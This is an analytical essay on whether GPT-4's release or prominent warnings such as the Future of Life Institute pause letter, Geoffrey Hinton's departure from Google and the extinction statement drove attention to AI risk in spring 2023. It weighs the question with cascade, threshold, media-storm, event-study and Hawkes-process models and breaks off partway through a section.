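# What drove attention to AI risk in 2023: new models or prominent warnings?

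## The four events of spring 2023 and the two explanations

Public attention to the risks of artificial intelligence rose around four events between March and May 2023. On 14 March, OpenAI launched GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. About two weeks later, news broke of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. On 1 May, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

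GPT-4 was a *capability release*, the public launch of an AI system that can visibly do more than earlier ones. Hinton's departure and the extinction statement were *elite endorsements*, public statements by prominent scientists, executives or other well-known people that an AI risk is serious. The pause letter has elements of both, so it is the hardest of the four to interpret.

### Before GPT-4

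AI was already in the news when GPT-4 arrived. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a report that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

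The technology behind ChatGPT was not especially new. According to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022), it was built from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. On 30 November, anyone could begin trying it on a web page. The definition of a capability release needs the word "visibly" because the public cannot react to a model that stays inside a laboratory.

Google and Microsoft announced competing products on consecutive days in February. On the 6th, Pichai (2023) introduced Google's chatbot Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey*, though only to "trusted testers", with a public version to follow within weeks. On the 7th, Microsoft (2023) unveiled a version of its Bing search engine with a chat feature, running on an OpenAI model that the company described as "more powerful than ChatGPT". This was a limited preview, and most people could only try sample queries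 and join a waiting list. Still, some users had access to a system beyond ChatGPT five weeks before GPT-4 was released. Measuring attention from 14 March therefore risks crediting GPT-4 with interest that ChatGPT and Bing had already generated.

### From GPT-4 to the extinction statement

The most quotable result in OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement was the model's score on a simulated bar exam, which was around the top 10% of test takers, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Access to the new model was limited. Capelouto (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that 'surpasses ChatGPT'* that it was available to paying ChatGPT subscribers. OpenAI capped how much they could use it, put software developers on a waiting list and held back the image feature. It also conceded that in casual conversation the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle". Most people probably saw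 the evidence of a leap second-hand, through exam scores and demonstrations in the news.

OpenAI warned in its launch announcement that GPT-4's additional capabilities created new risks, and said it had engaged more than 50 experts to test the model for them. So even the closest thing to a pure capability release that spring included some expert concern alongside the exam results. Anthropic, a rival company, also introduced its Claude chatbot that day, 14 March.

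The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, but wide reporting of it began on 29 March. The difference matters because only about two weeks separate the letter from GPT-4. Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), an online forum post of the text, is time-stamped 04:04 on the 29th, and Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) was up at Fortune by 6:34 a.m. Eastern time that day. The research institute Mila, in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), also gives the 29th as the day Bengio, its founder, signed.

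The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) reports that the letter was under embargo and that someone shared it on social media too early, which probably explains the mismatch. The 22nd would then be the date on the text sent to early signatories, although the institute does not say so explicitly. For the general public's response, the relevant date is 29 March, which is fifteen days after GPT-4's release rather than the eight implied by the printed date.

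The signatories called on all laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Bengio, a Turing Award winner. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the other signatories learned of it only when the institute approached them. Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first morning, while Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) reported more than 1,000. The first-day count is slightly unreliable because some people maliciously added false names before the institute tightened its checks. Two days later the total had passed 1,800, according to Reuters' *AI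 experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and it has since reached 31,810.

Prominent opponents spoke out just as fast. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the proposed moratorium "a terrible idea". The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan both objected that the letter fed the hype around AI and directed attention to the wrong harms. A count of articles about the letter therefore includes articles arguing that it was mistaken. In the same week, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. Several days after the letter, 19 current and former leaders of the field's main academic society published their own warning.

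On Monday 1 May, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Hinton had resigned from Google after more than a decade there. Hinton, then 75 and often called "the Godfather of A.I.", had shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technology behind chatbots. He had given notice in April and had signed neither of the spring's two letters. He told Metz that he feared a flood of false images and text, then the loss of jobs, and eventually a threat to humanity.

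Hinton's departure from Google was a little less dramatic than the headlines suggested. He said his age had also played a part, the BBC reported in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. DW quoted him in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* as saying that Google had "acted very responsibly".

Two government events followed in May. On May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four companies. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists them as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden dropped by and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to the Associated Press' *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023). On May 16,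 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee with two other witnesses, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus of New York University (transcript in Hendrix, 2023).

The effects of these occasions could easily be mistaken for effects of the four main events. A count of news stories from the week after Hinton's announcement includes coverage of the White House meeting, and a count from the two weeks before the extinction statement includes coverage of the Senate hearing. Altman's testimony was also an elite endorsement, since he publicly warned the senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Biden's remark arguably counts as one too.

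The extinction statement came out on Tuesday 30 May. Its 22 words begin "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and do not mention any model, company or remedy. Roose reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), about a third of the pause letter's first-day total. They included Hinton as well as Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran three of the leading laboratories. None of these four had signed the pause letter. Bengio signed again, but LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so this count is more reliable than the pause letter's.

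The table places all of these dates by their distance from GPT-4.

| Date | Days from GPT-4 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | −104 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public | Capability release |
| 6 February 2023 | −36 | Google announces Bard | Announcement; testers only |
| 7 February | −35 | Microsoft previews the new Bing | Capability release; limited access |
| 14 March | 0 | OpenAI launches GPT-4 | Capability release |
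| 29 March | +15 | Wide reporting of the pause letter begins (text dated 22 March) | Elite endorsement that names a model |
| 1 May | +48 | Hinton announces his departure from Google | Elite endorsement |
| 4 May | +51 | AI executives meet Harris and Biden | Government event |
| 16 May | +63 | Altman testifies in the Senate | Government event and elite endorsement |
| 30 May | +77 | Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement | Elite endorsement |

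### What people were reacting to

One explanation for the rise in attention is that people reacted to what the systems could do. Millions had used ChatGPT to answer questions and write on demand before anyone published a letter asking for a pause. Three and a half months after its launch, they heard that its successor could do well on a bar exam. They could see that something had changed without an expert telling them. On this view, the warnings were one more response to the same releases. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on the day of the extinction statement, dated the growing concern from ChatGPT's launch. Earlier warnings also support this explanation. Kahn noted that Musk had sounded the alarm before, so a celebrity warning was not new in March 2023.

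The other explanation is that people reacted to who was giving the warnings. Few people can judge from using a chatbot whether language models threaten their job, let alone humanity, and OpenAI itself said the improvement in GPT-4 was easy to miss in ordinary conversation. People therefore look to experts. The arguments were not new (the pause letter's footnotes include books from 2016, 2017 and 2019), but Hinton had only just publicly endorsed them, and the heads of the AI laboratories then did the same.

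The Associated Press, in *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023), said that warning about AI had become a popular pastime, taken up by figures as different as Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger, but that the concerns of insiders were "attracting particular attention". If that is right, who gave the warning mattered at least as much as what it said. But a version of the story in The Christian Science Monitor, *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*, also mentioned a "spasm of AI introductions in recent months", so its readers met both explanations in one article.

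The two explanations predict increases in public reaction on different dates. If releases drove a given measure of reaction, it should have risen after 30 November, 7 February and 14 March, and barely changed on 1 May or 30 May, when no launch on GPT-4's scale took place. If endorsements drove it, it should have risen noticeably on 1 May and 30 May and only modestly on 14 March.

A jump on 29 March would fit either story. The pause letter's central demand has GPT-4 in it as the threshold, and the footnote to its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" consists of two papers about GPT-4, one of them OpenAI's own technical report. Fortune (2023) later described the letter simply as a response to the model's release. Supporters saw the connection as well: in the comments under Stein-Perlman's post, Greg Colbourn argued for acting while "the shock of GPT-4 is still fresh".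 Readers drawn in that day may have been reacting to Musk and Bengio, or they may have been hearing properly about GPT-4 for the first time. (Whether GPT-4 prompted the letter's organisers to act is a separate question from what moved the public.)

*Attention* here means how much people write about, search for or mention a subject, whatever they think of it. *Concern* means how worried people tell pollsters they are. A student who looks up ChatGPT for help with an essay adds to attention but may feel no concern, and someone who has not read about AI in months can still tell a pollster that it is frightening.

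News coverage, search interest and opinion polls may therefore give different answers. An editor can build a story from a list of famous names within hours of its release. Someone searching online may only want to try the product. Polls include many people who noticed neither the product nor the names. GPT-4 could have increased searches and Hinton's warnings could have increased news coverage, while poll results stayed the same. That possibility complicates any theory in which a single event sets off a self-reinforcing spread of alarm, because the triggering event might differ between measures.

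## What cascade theories say about triggers

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how alarm about a risk can reinforce itself. They started from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people get their examples of poisoned water or crashed planes from the news and from each other. Hearing about a risk more often makes it seem more likely, which leads people to bring it up more often. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an *availability cascade*.

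People keep a cascade going for two reasons. In an *informational cascade*, they believe in a danger because others seem to, following earlier people's choices and disregarding their own evidence. In a *reputational cascade*, they voice a belief because doing so has become safe or rewarding.

Informational and reputational cascades can reinforce each other. Suppose two residents say that a waste dump is dangerous, and a third doubts it but agrees aloud so as not to look stupid or callous. A fourth hears all three agree and becomes sincerely afraid, although she would have felt safe if she had known about the third's doubts. People can therefore express much more fear in public than they feel in private, which is why Kuran and Sunstein wanted policy makers to pay special attention to anonymous polls.

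Their longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a dump that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and local papers began reporting that residents were worried. In June 1978 frightening newspaper stories caught the attention of Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby. She organised a petition, went door to door and once took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. President Carter declared an emergency that August, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites across the country. Later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents, but in 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems.

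A *trigger* here means an event that starts a cascade whose final size far exceeds the event's direct effect. Kuran and Sunstein wrote that an availability cascade generally has a "salient event" behind it, but the trigger at Love Canal is surprisingly hard to identify. The overflow came two years before the national uproar, and the newspaper stories, Gibbs' campaign and the state's declaration of a health emergency are also candidates. In a footnote, Kuran and Sunstein conceded that small events can make a huge difference and that people cannot always identify them afterwards.

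In cascade theories, a cascade occurs when some people's fear frightens others, whose reactions then frighten more. This requires people to differ in how easily they take alarm, because if they were all equally sensitive, they would all become alarmed at once. If one event makes millions of people notice a danger "simultaneously and independently", their alarm may be widespread and may even change the law, but it is not a cascade because nobody caught it from anyone else. Millions of people who each tried ChatGPT at home in 2023 and each felt uneasy would therefore not amount to a cascade, however large the resulting jump in a poll.

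Kuran and Sunstein use the term *availability entrepreneurs* for people who try to start a cascade by making a risk salient. Gibbs was one, and so was the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned in 1989 against Alar, a chemical used on apples, and wanted the story "to achieve a life of its own". The term does not imply bad faith, since many of these campaigners believe what they say, and some draw overdue attention to a real problem. Describing the events of 2023 as a cascade therefore does not imply that they were a panic.

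The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety fit the description of availability entrepreneurs fairly well. Each prepared a text, collected signatures from well-known people and released both to the press. Hinton fits it less well because he spoke for himself, although he did leave Google in order to be heard. If the organisers were availability entrepreneurs, they timed their warnings for when the public would be receptive, and two weeks after GPT-4's release was a good time to ask for a pause. A large response to the letter could then partly reflect its timing.

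Cascades can also stay inside one group. AI researchers might have followed one another in speaking out while the general public reacted to something else, or hardly reacted. In that case, a growing list of signatures would be good evidence of a cascade among researchers but not among the public.

### How a few early choices can settle the matter

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) had already modeled the informational part mathematically. In a version of the model adapted to risk, people in a long line decide one after another whether a danger is serious. Yes and no are equally likely to be right at the outset. Each person receives one private piece of evidence, a *signal*, which is right 70% of the time. Each person can also see all the earlier decisions, but not the signals behind them. Anyone who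 finds yes and no equally likely flips a coin.

The first person has only their own signal, so they follow it. The second can infer the first person's signal from that choice. If their own signal matches it, they choose the same answer. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and the second person flips a coin.

Now suppose that the first two people have both chosen yes, but the third has a signal for no. The first person's choice reveals a yes signal, which exactly cancels the third person's own. That leaves the second person's choice. It is weaker evidence than a signal, because it may have come from a coin flip, but it is still worth something:

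- If yes is the right answer, the second person had an 85% chance of choosing yes (70% from a correct signal, plus half of the remaining 30%).
- If no is the right answer, the chance was 65% (30% from a mistaken signal, plus half of the remaining 70%).

The odds are therefore 85 to 65 in favour of yes, a probability of about 57%, so the third person should choose yes despite having evidence for no. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen yes with either signal, and so learns nothing from that choice. This puts the fourth person in the same position as the third, and the same is true of everyone after them. Everyone from the third person on therefore chooses yes, whatever their private evidence.

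When each person's signal is right 70% of the time, a cascade ends up right about 75% of the time. Suppose the right answer is yes. The first two people both choose yes with probability 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%, and both choose no with probability 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, their choices cancel, and the third person decides as if first in line. The probability that a cascade is right is therefore 59.5 / (59.5 + 19.5). For signals of accuracy *p*, the formula is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%.

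So a million people in a cascade do only slightly better than one person alone, who would be right 70% of the time. If they pooled their signals instead, a majority vote among 25 of them would be right about 98% of the time.

In this model, just two people who happen to come first can trigger a cascade, even if one of them chose by flipping a coin. A single person can also trigger one if that person is known to be better informed. Suppose the first person's signal is right 75% of the time and everyone else's 70%. The second person should then defer to the first even when their own signal disagrees, and so should everybody after them. Hinton looks like a natural candidate for this role, given his standing in the field. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought it often unrealistic that one leader would be entirely decisive, and instead expected early experts to have disproportionate influence.

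A purely informational cascade is also easy to break. Everyone can work out that the whole line of decisions rests on one or two signals, so Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a public announcement less informative than a single private signal can make people consult their own evidence again. At Love Canal, by contrast, fear survived years of reassuring studies, probably because questioning it was risky as well as unpopular. If concern about AI had spread only because people assumed that others knew better, a rebuttal from someone like Andrew Ng or Yann LeCun could have undone much of it. Concern that outlasted such rebuttals would need another basis, such as social pressure or good evidence.

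The model fits some of the spring's events better than others. In the model, people see others' choices but not the reasons for them. Hinton explained in interviews what had changed his mind, so listeners could weigh his reasons as well as his decision. The extinction statement fits the model much more closely because its single sentence and list of names showed who had signed but not why.

### Why a large outcome need not have a large trigger

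Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people milling around in a square. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must start rioting before that person will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two lead the person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

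If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks the same window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends there. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and "a demented troublemaker" among solid citizens in the second, even though 99 of the 100 people are identical.

The result also holds without the artificially neat row of thresholds. Granovetter tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. When the standard deviation (the spread of thresholds around that average) rises past about 12.2, the final number of rioters jumps from around 6 to nearly 100. He then considered a large city in which thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. Slightly more than half of those crowds would produce either no rioters or exactly one,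 although they all came from the same population.

The size of an outcome is therefore weak evidence of the size of its trigger. Suppose that Hinton's departure drew ten times as much coverage as an equally serious warning a year earlier. That would not make Hinton ten times as persuasive. The two warnings might have been equally persuasive but reached audiences that differed in how readily people followed one another. Likewise, a small response to an event is poor evidence that the event was unimportant, since one more willing follower might have set off a larger response.

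Thresholds can also change. Granovetter stressed that a person's threshold depends on the situation, including the benefits and drawbacks of acting. GPT-4 could therefore have mattered by lowering thresholds, even if it was not the trigger. A researcher who in 2022 would have spoken out only after fifty colleagues had done so might have needed just five after seeing the new model. If so, GPT-4 made researchers readier to speak out, and the pause letter set off the cascade. Both would have been necessary, and there would be no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

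### How one story lowers the bar for the next

Newsrooms have something like thresholds too. Whether an editor prints a scientist's warning depends partly on what has been in the news lately. *When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) traces this idea to Kepplinger and Habermeier, who argued in 1995 that a *key event* can start a wave of reporting on similar events. Those events need not become more common, because the threshold for reporting them drops and editors print stories they would once have left out.

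Vasterman, another media researcher, went further in 2005 with the idea of a "media hype", in which news coverage itself generates more news coverage. Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave (2014), in *Two faces of media attention*, assumed less about the cause. They defined a *media storm* as coverage of one subject that suddenly jumps and then stays high, in practice for at least a week.

Coverage of police killings in the United States shows that news attention can increase sharply without a noticeable change in the underlying problem. The New York Times averaged a little over 100 articles a year on police use of deadly force in the decade before August 2014. That month, after an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot Michael Brown, it published 179. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, George Floyd's death in 2020 led Boydstun to investigate why some events set off a surge of coverage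 when very similar ones do not.

A lower threshold for news coverage is a more modest mechanism than an availability cascade, because it can raise the number of articles even if no reader becomes more worried and no expert influences another. In 2023, interest in GPT-4 could have made editors more willing to put the pause letter on their front pages, and the pause letter could have done the same for Hinton's warning. The jump on 1 May would then partly reflect how newsworthy AI had already become.

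Media storms also have a typical length. Litterer and colleagues found that most peak within a few days and then decline gradually, usually over at least two weeks. The New York Times storms that Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave studied lasted 16 days on average. The four events that spring came 15, 33 and 29 days apart. An ordinary storm over GPT-4 could therefore still have been under way when the pause letter appeared, even if the two were unrelated. But an ordinary storm over the pause letter should have ended by mid-April, more than two weeks before Hinton's announcement.

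### What three accounts predict

These theories suggest three accounts of the spring.

In the *single trigger* account, one event started a cascade and the alarm then grew by itself. This account fits either explanation, because the trigger could have been a new model (GPT-4) or a prominent warning (the pause letter).

In the *separate shocks* account, each of the four events drew attention for its own reasons, and each burst then faded.

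In the *common cause* account, the same thing lay behind all the warnings, most plausibly the visible progress of AI systems from ChatGPT to GPT-4. Granovetter borrowed an example of this from the sociologist Max Weber. When a shower begins and everyone on a street puts up an umbrella, they are responding to the rain and not to each other. (He added that some people probably do watch what others are doing with their umbrellas.)

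The table sets out what each account leads one to expect.

| | Single trigger | Separate shocks | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The rise starts at the trigger and continues between events. Later warnings happen partly because of earlier ones. | Each jump starts at its own event. The four could have come in any order. | Releases come before warnings. The warnings could have come in any order, and without one of them the others would still have happened. |
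| Size | Out of proportion to the trigger. Later events draw more attention than equally newsworthy earlier ones, until few people are left to join. | In proportion to how newsworthy each event is, wherever it falls in the sequence. | The background level rises with releases and with use of the systems. Warnings add spikes on top. |
| Decay | Slow, with a higher background level after each event. If the cascade is purely informational, a little contrary news may end it. | Attention returns to its earlier level, provided the next event leaves it enough time. | Spikes fade, but the background level stays up while people go on using capable systems. |
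| Effect on concern | Concern rises along with attention or soon after it, and tends to last. If the cascade is mainly reputational, anonymous polls move less than public statements. | Concern rises briefly after each event, or not at all. | Concern starts rising before the warnings, including among people who never hear them. |

The background level of news coverage between the spikes on 1 May and 30 May is more useful for choosing between these accounts than the spikes themselves. All three accounts allow for newspapers covering a famous scientist's resignation on 1 May, whatever led him to resign, and the same is true of the coverage on 30 May. If the background level fell back to its early March level after each spike, the separate shocks account would look best. If it stayed up, it should have risen after both warnings and releases under the single trigger account, but only after releases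 under the common cause account.

Two of the accounts could easily both be true. GPT-4 might have prompted Hinton and the Future of Life Institute independently, giving their warnings a common cause, and news coverage of each warning might still have faded within two weeks.

### Whether cascade accounts can be wrong

The most serious objection to the cascade theories is that they can fit any outcome after the fact. A sharp rise in attention after the pause letter can be attributed to the right mix of thresholds among the public, and a weak response to a gap in those thresholds. Lasting concern can be explained by social pressure, and concern that vanished by an informational cascade that a small piece of news broke. With four events to choose from, it is also easy to find one that looks like a trigger.

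Granovetter recognised this problem, noting that one can always work out people's thresholds from the order in which they acted, and called the procedure "tautological". He also described a test that the threshold model could fail. David Dozier had data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. He used 18 of the villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, then used those estimates to predict adoption in the other five. The model predicted far better than standard methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less than half. Granovetter advised caution even about the successes, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured beforehand.

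Nobody can rerun the spring of 2023 to test whether new models or prominent warnings drove attention to AI risk, but one can decide in advance which observations would count against each explanation.

The clearest evidence against a single trigger would be attention that had fallen back to its early-March level by late April. The single-trigger account would also be weaker if warnings from equally prominent people got the same coverage before and after the supposed trigger, or if those who spoke out had made up their minds without knowing what the others thought. A more direct measure is the *branching ratio*, the average number of further mentions that each mention of a subject directly sets off. If it were close to zero, very little of the attention could have been self-reinforcing.

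Kuran and Sunstein expected sceptics to fall silent as a cascade proceeds, because dissent becomes risky and they start to doubt their own views. But in 2023 prominent critics attacked the pause letter within days, and two months later LeCun was still declining to join his fellow Turing Award winners in warning about AI risk. A reputational cascade may have occurred in some circles, but it cannot have spread through the whole field.

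The separate shocks account would be doubtful if attention grew on days when nothing happened, or if the background level was higher after each event than before it. If a minor warning in May got coverage that a similar one had failed to get in January, the events were not separate, because something in between had made coverage easier to get.

The common cause account would be weaker if the background level of attention rose after 1 May or 30 May without a major new release. It would also be weaker if concern increased only among people who had heard the warnings, or if those giving the warnings said an earlier warning had moved them more than the systems had. Musk's earlier warnings already weaken the account slightly, because progress in 2023 cannot explain why he began giving them, though it may explain why people listened to him that spring.

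The second half of April is a better period for these tests than the second half of May. By then an ordinary storm over the pause letter would have ended, and Hinton had not yet spoken, so it would be hard to attribute high attention to separate shocks. In May, Altman testified to the Senate on the 16th, just when a storm over Hinton should have been dying away.

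## How far timing can show what caused a spike

All of these tests credit a change in attention to something that happened at about the same time. Financial economists routinely do the same to estimate how a piece of news affected a company's share price. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes their usual method, the *event study*. Economists choose an *event window*, the days before and after an event over which they measure the change in price. They use an earlier period to estimate how the price would normally have changed, then subtract that expected change from the actual one and credit the difference to the event.

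MacKinlay's example used 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies, but each event of spring 2023 happened only once, which makes small effects very hard to detect. MacKinlay calculated that if an event moves share prices by as much as they ordinarily fluctuate, a study of 20 companies will detect the effect 99% of the time, but a study of one company only 17% of the time. A study of one company would have an 85% chance of detecting an effect about three times that size. A count of articles about AI risk is like a single company, so only large jumps will stand out.

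Longer windows make it harder to link a spike to an event because they include more unrelated fluctuation. If daily fluctuations are independent, a 16-day window has four times as much noise, measured by standard deviation, as a one-day window. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, judged short event studies "quite reliable" but found serious limitations in those that run for a year or more.

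### A worked example

Public health researchers use a related method, the *interrupted time series*. They fit a trend to the period before an event, extend it as if the event had not happened, and check whether the later data depart from it. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) applied the method to Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital records, it estimated that the ban reduced admissions for acute coronary events by 11%.

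The standard regression is

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*X* + *b*₃(*T* − *T*₀)*X*

*Y* is the count on day *T*, and *T*₀ is the day of the event. *X* is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The starting level is *b*₀, and the daily trend before the event is *b*₁. The level change, *b*₂, is the immediate jump. The slope change, *b*₃, is the daily trend after the event minus the daily trend before it.

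In this invented example, a newspaper database has 40 articles about AI risk on day 0, and the count rises by 2 a day. When a warning comes out on day 10, the count jumps to 100 and then falls by 3 a day.

| Day | Articles (invented) | Expected from the earlier trend | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| 9 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| 10 (warning) | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 12 | 94 | 64 | 30 |
| 14 | 88 | 68 | 20 |
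| 16 | 82 | 72 | 10 |
| 18 | 76 | 76 | 0 |

The regression gives *b*₀ = 40, *b*₁ = 2, *b*₂ = 40 and *b*₃ = −5, where *b*₃ is the change in the daily trend from +2 to −3. The excess over the eight days from day 10 to day 17 totals 180 articles. Ignoring the trend and comparing those eight days with the average of the ten days before the warning would give 324. The extra 144 articles come from a rise that was already under way, and coverage may also have been rising before GPT-4.

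The 2016 tutorial printed the formula with *T* in place of (*T* − *T*₀), and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected it in a corrigendum. In the invented example, the earlier version would give a level change of 90 instead of 40, because it measures the gap between the two lines on day 0, ten days before the event.

In real data, news coverage usually fades along a curve, so a straight-line projection will eventually be too low. Busy days also tend to follow busy days, so a regression that treats each day as independent will make the result look more certain than it is.

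### Which of the events timing can separate

The gaps between events limit how long an event window can be. The table's third column gives the longest window that starts on the day of the earlier event and ends before the later one. The fourth column gives the widest windows that can be centred on the two events without overlapping.

| Pair of events | Days apart | Longest window from the earlier event | Widest centred windows | Weekly totals | Monthly totals |
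|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and reports of the pause letter | 15 | 15 days | 7 days either side | Separate | Both in March |
| Reports of the pause letter and Hinton's departure | 33 | 33 days | 16 days either side | Separate | Separate |
| Hinton's departure and the White House meeting | 3 | 3 days | 1 day either side | Same week | Both in May |
| Hinton's departure and the extinction statement | 29 | 29 days | 14 days either side | Separate | Both in May |

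Hinton's announcement came on a Monday and the White House meeting on the Thursday of the same week. A weekly total therefore combines them, whether the week starts on Sunday or Monday, and no later analysis can separate them.

Monthly data make it even harder to tell what caused a spike. March includes both GPT-4 and the pause letter, and May includes Hinton's departure, both government events and the extinction statement. April includes none of the four main events, but it would include most of the response to the pause letter, which came out with only three days of March left. Someone looking at a monthly chart could easily miss the cause of a rise in April.

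Coarse data also make any effect harder to detect. In MacKinlay's calculations for 50 companies and a 1% change in price, the chance of detection was 94% with daily data, 35% with weekly data and 12% with monthly data.

Measuring an event's effect also requires a quiet period before it, to show the normal level of attention. If each earlier event set off a media storm of average length (16 days), there would have been 19 quiet days between the storm over Bing and GPT-4, and 17 before Hinton's announcement. The pause letter and the extinction statement would have had none, because the letter came during the storm over GPT-4 and the statement during the one over Altman's Senate testimony.

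GPT-4, a capability release, and Hinton's departure, an elite endorsement, are therefore the easiest of the four to measure. The fairest comparison between them is probably the first three days after each, because after that the White House meeting makes the effect of Hinton's departure harder to isolate.

### Outside input and echoes

Suppose 1,000 more articles than expected appear after a warning. Editors might have commissioned all of them because of the warning. Or they might have commissioned 100 because of the warning and the other 900 because of articles that had already appeared. An event study would give the same estimate in both cases, but only the second looks like a cascade.

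The *Hawkes process*, a model that researchers also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks, treats the two sources separately. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, set it out as

rate of mentions now = outside input + echoes of all earlier mentions

The outside input consists of mentions that would have occurred without any earlier ones, such as a reporter's account of a product launch. Each mention then temporarily raises the rate of further mentions, an effect that usually shrinks over time. The branching ratio, *n*, is the average number of further mentions that each mention directly sets off.

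One outside mention directly sets off *n* others on average. Each of those sets off *n* more, which makes *n*² in the second round, *n*³ in the third, and so on. As long as *n* is below 1, the total is

1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1/(1 − *n*)

One outside mention leads to 2 mentions in total when *n* is 0.5, and to 10 when *n* is 0.9, nine of them echoes. Echoes also take longer to die out when *n* is high. The original mention and its first three rounds of echoes make up 94% of the eventual total when *n* is 0.5, but only 34% when it is 0.9. If *n* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and attention keeps growing until something changes, such as people losing interest.

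The separate-shocks account of the spring implies a low branching ratio. The single-trigger account requires a ratio close to 1, or above 1 for a while. The common-cause account is mainly about the outside input, so it is compatible with almost any ratio.

*SIR-Hawkes* (2017) estimated branching ratios for three collections of retweet cascades. In two of them, including one on news, the most common value was about 0.2, which means one outside mention leads to 1.25 mentions in total, on average. The third, on YouTube videos, had a second cluster of values around 1.5. These figures describe the spread of individual tweets. A whole subject could easily have a higher ratio, because newspapers, broadcasters and politicians all respond to each other.

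### What the shape of a spike reveals

In *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function of a social system*, Crane and Sornette (2008) tried to distinguish outside shocks from word-of-mouth growth by the shape of the spike. They illustrated this with internet searches. Searches for "tsunami" jumped after the Asian tsunami of December 2004 and then declined slowly. Searches for "Harry Potter movie" climbed well before the film's release and fell in much the same way as they had risen.

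Crane and Sornette then examined daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos had either little activity or views that looked random. The other 10% had bursts of views, and Crane and Sornette sorted these videos by the share of each video's total views that fell on its busiest day.

They measured how fast views declined after the peak by fitting a curve of the form 1/*t*ᵖ, where *t* is the time since the peak. A higher *p* means a faster decline. The last column below shows views on the tenth day after the peak relative to the first, calculated from the typical *p* for each kind of burst.

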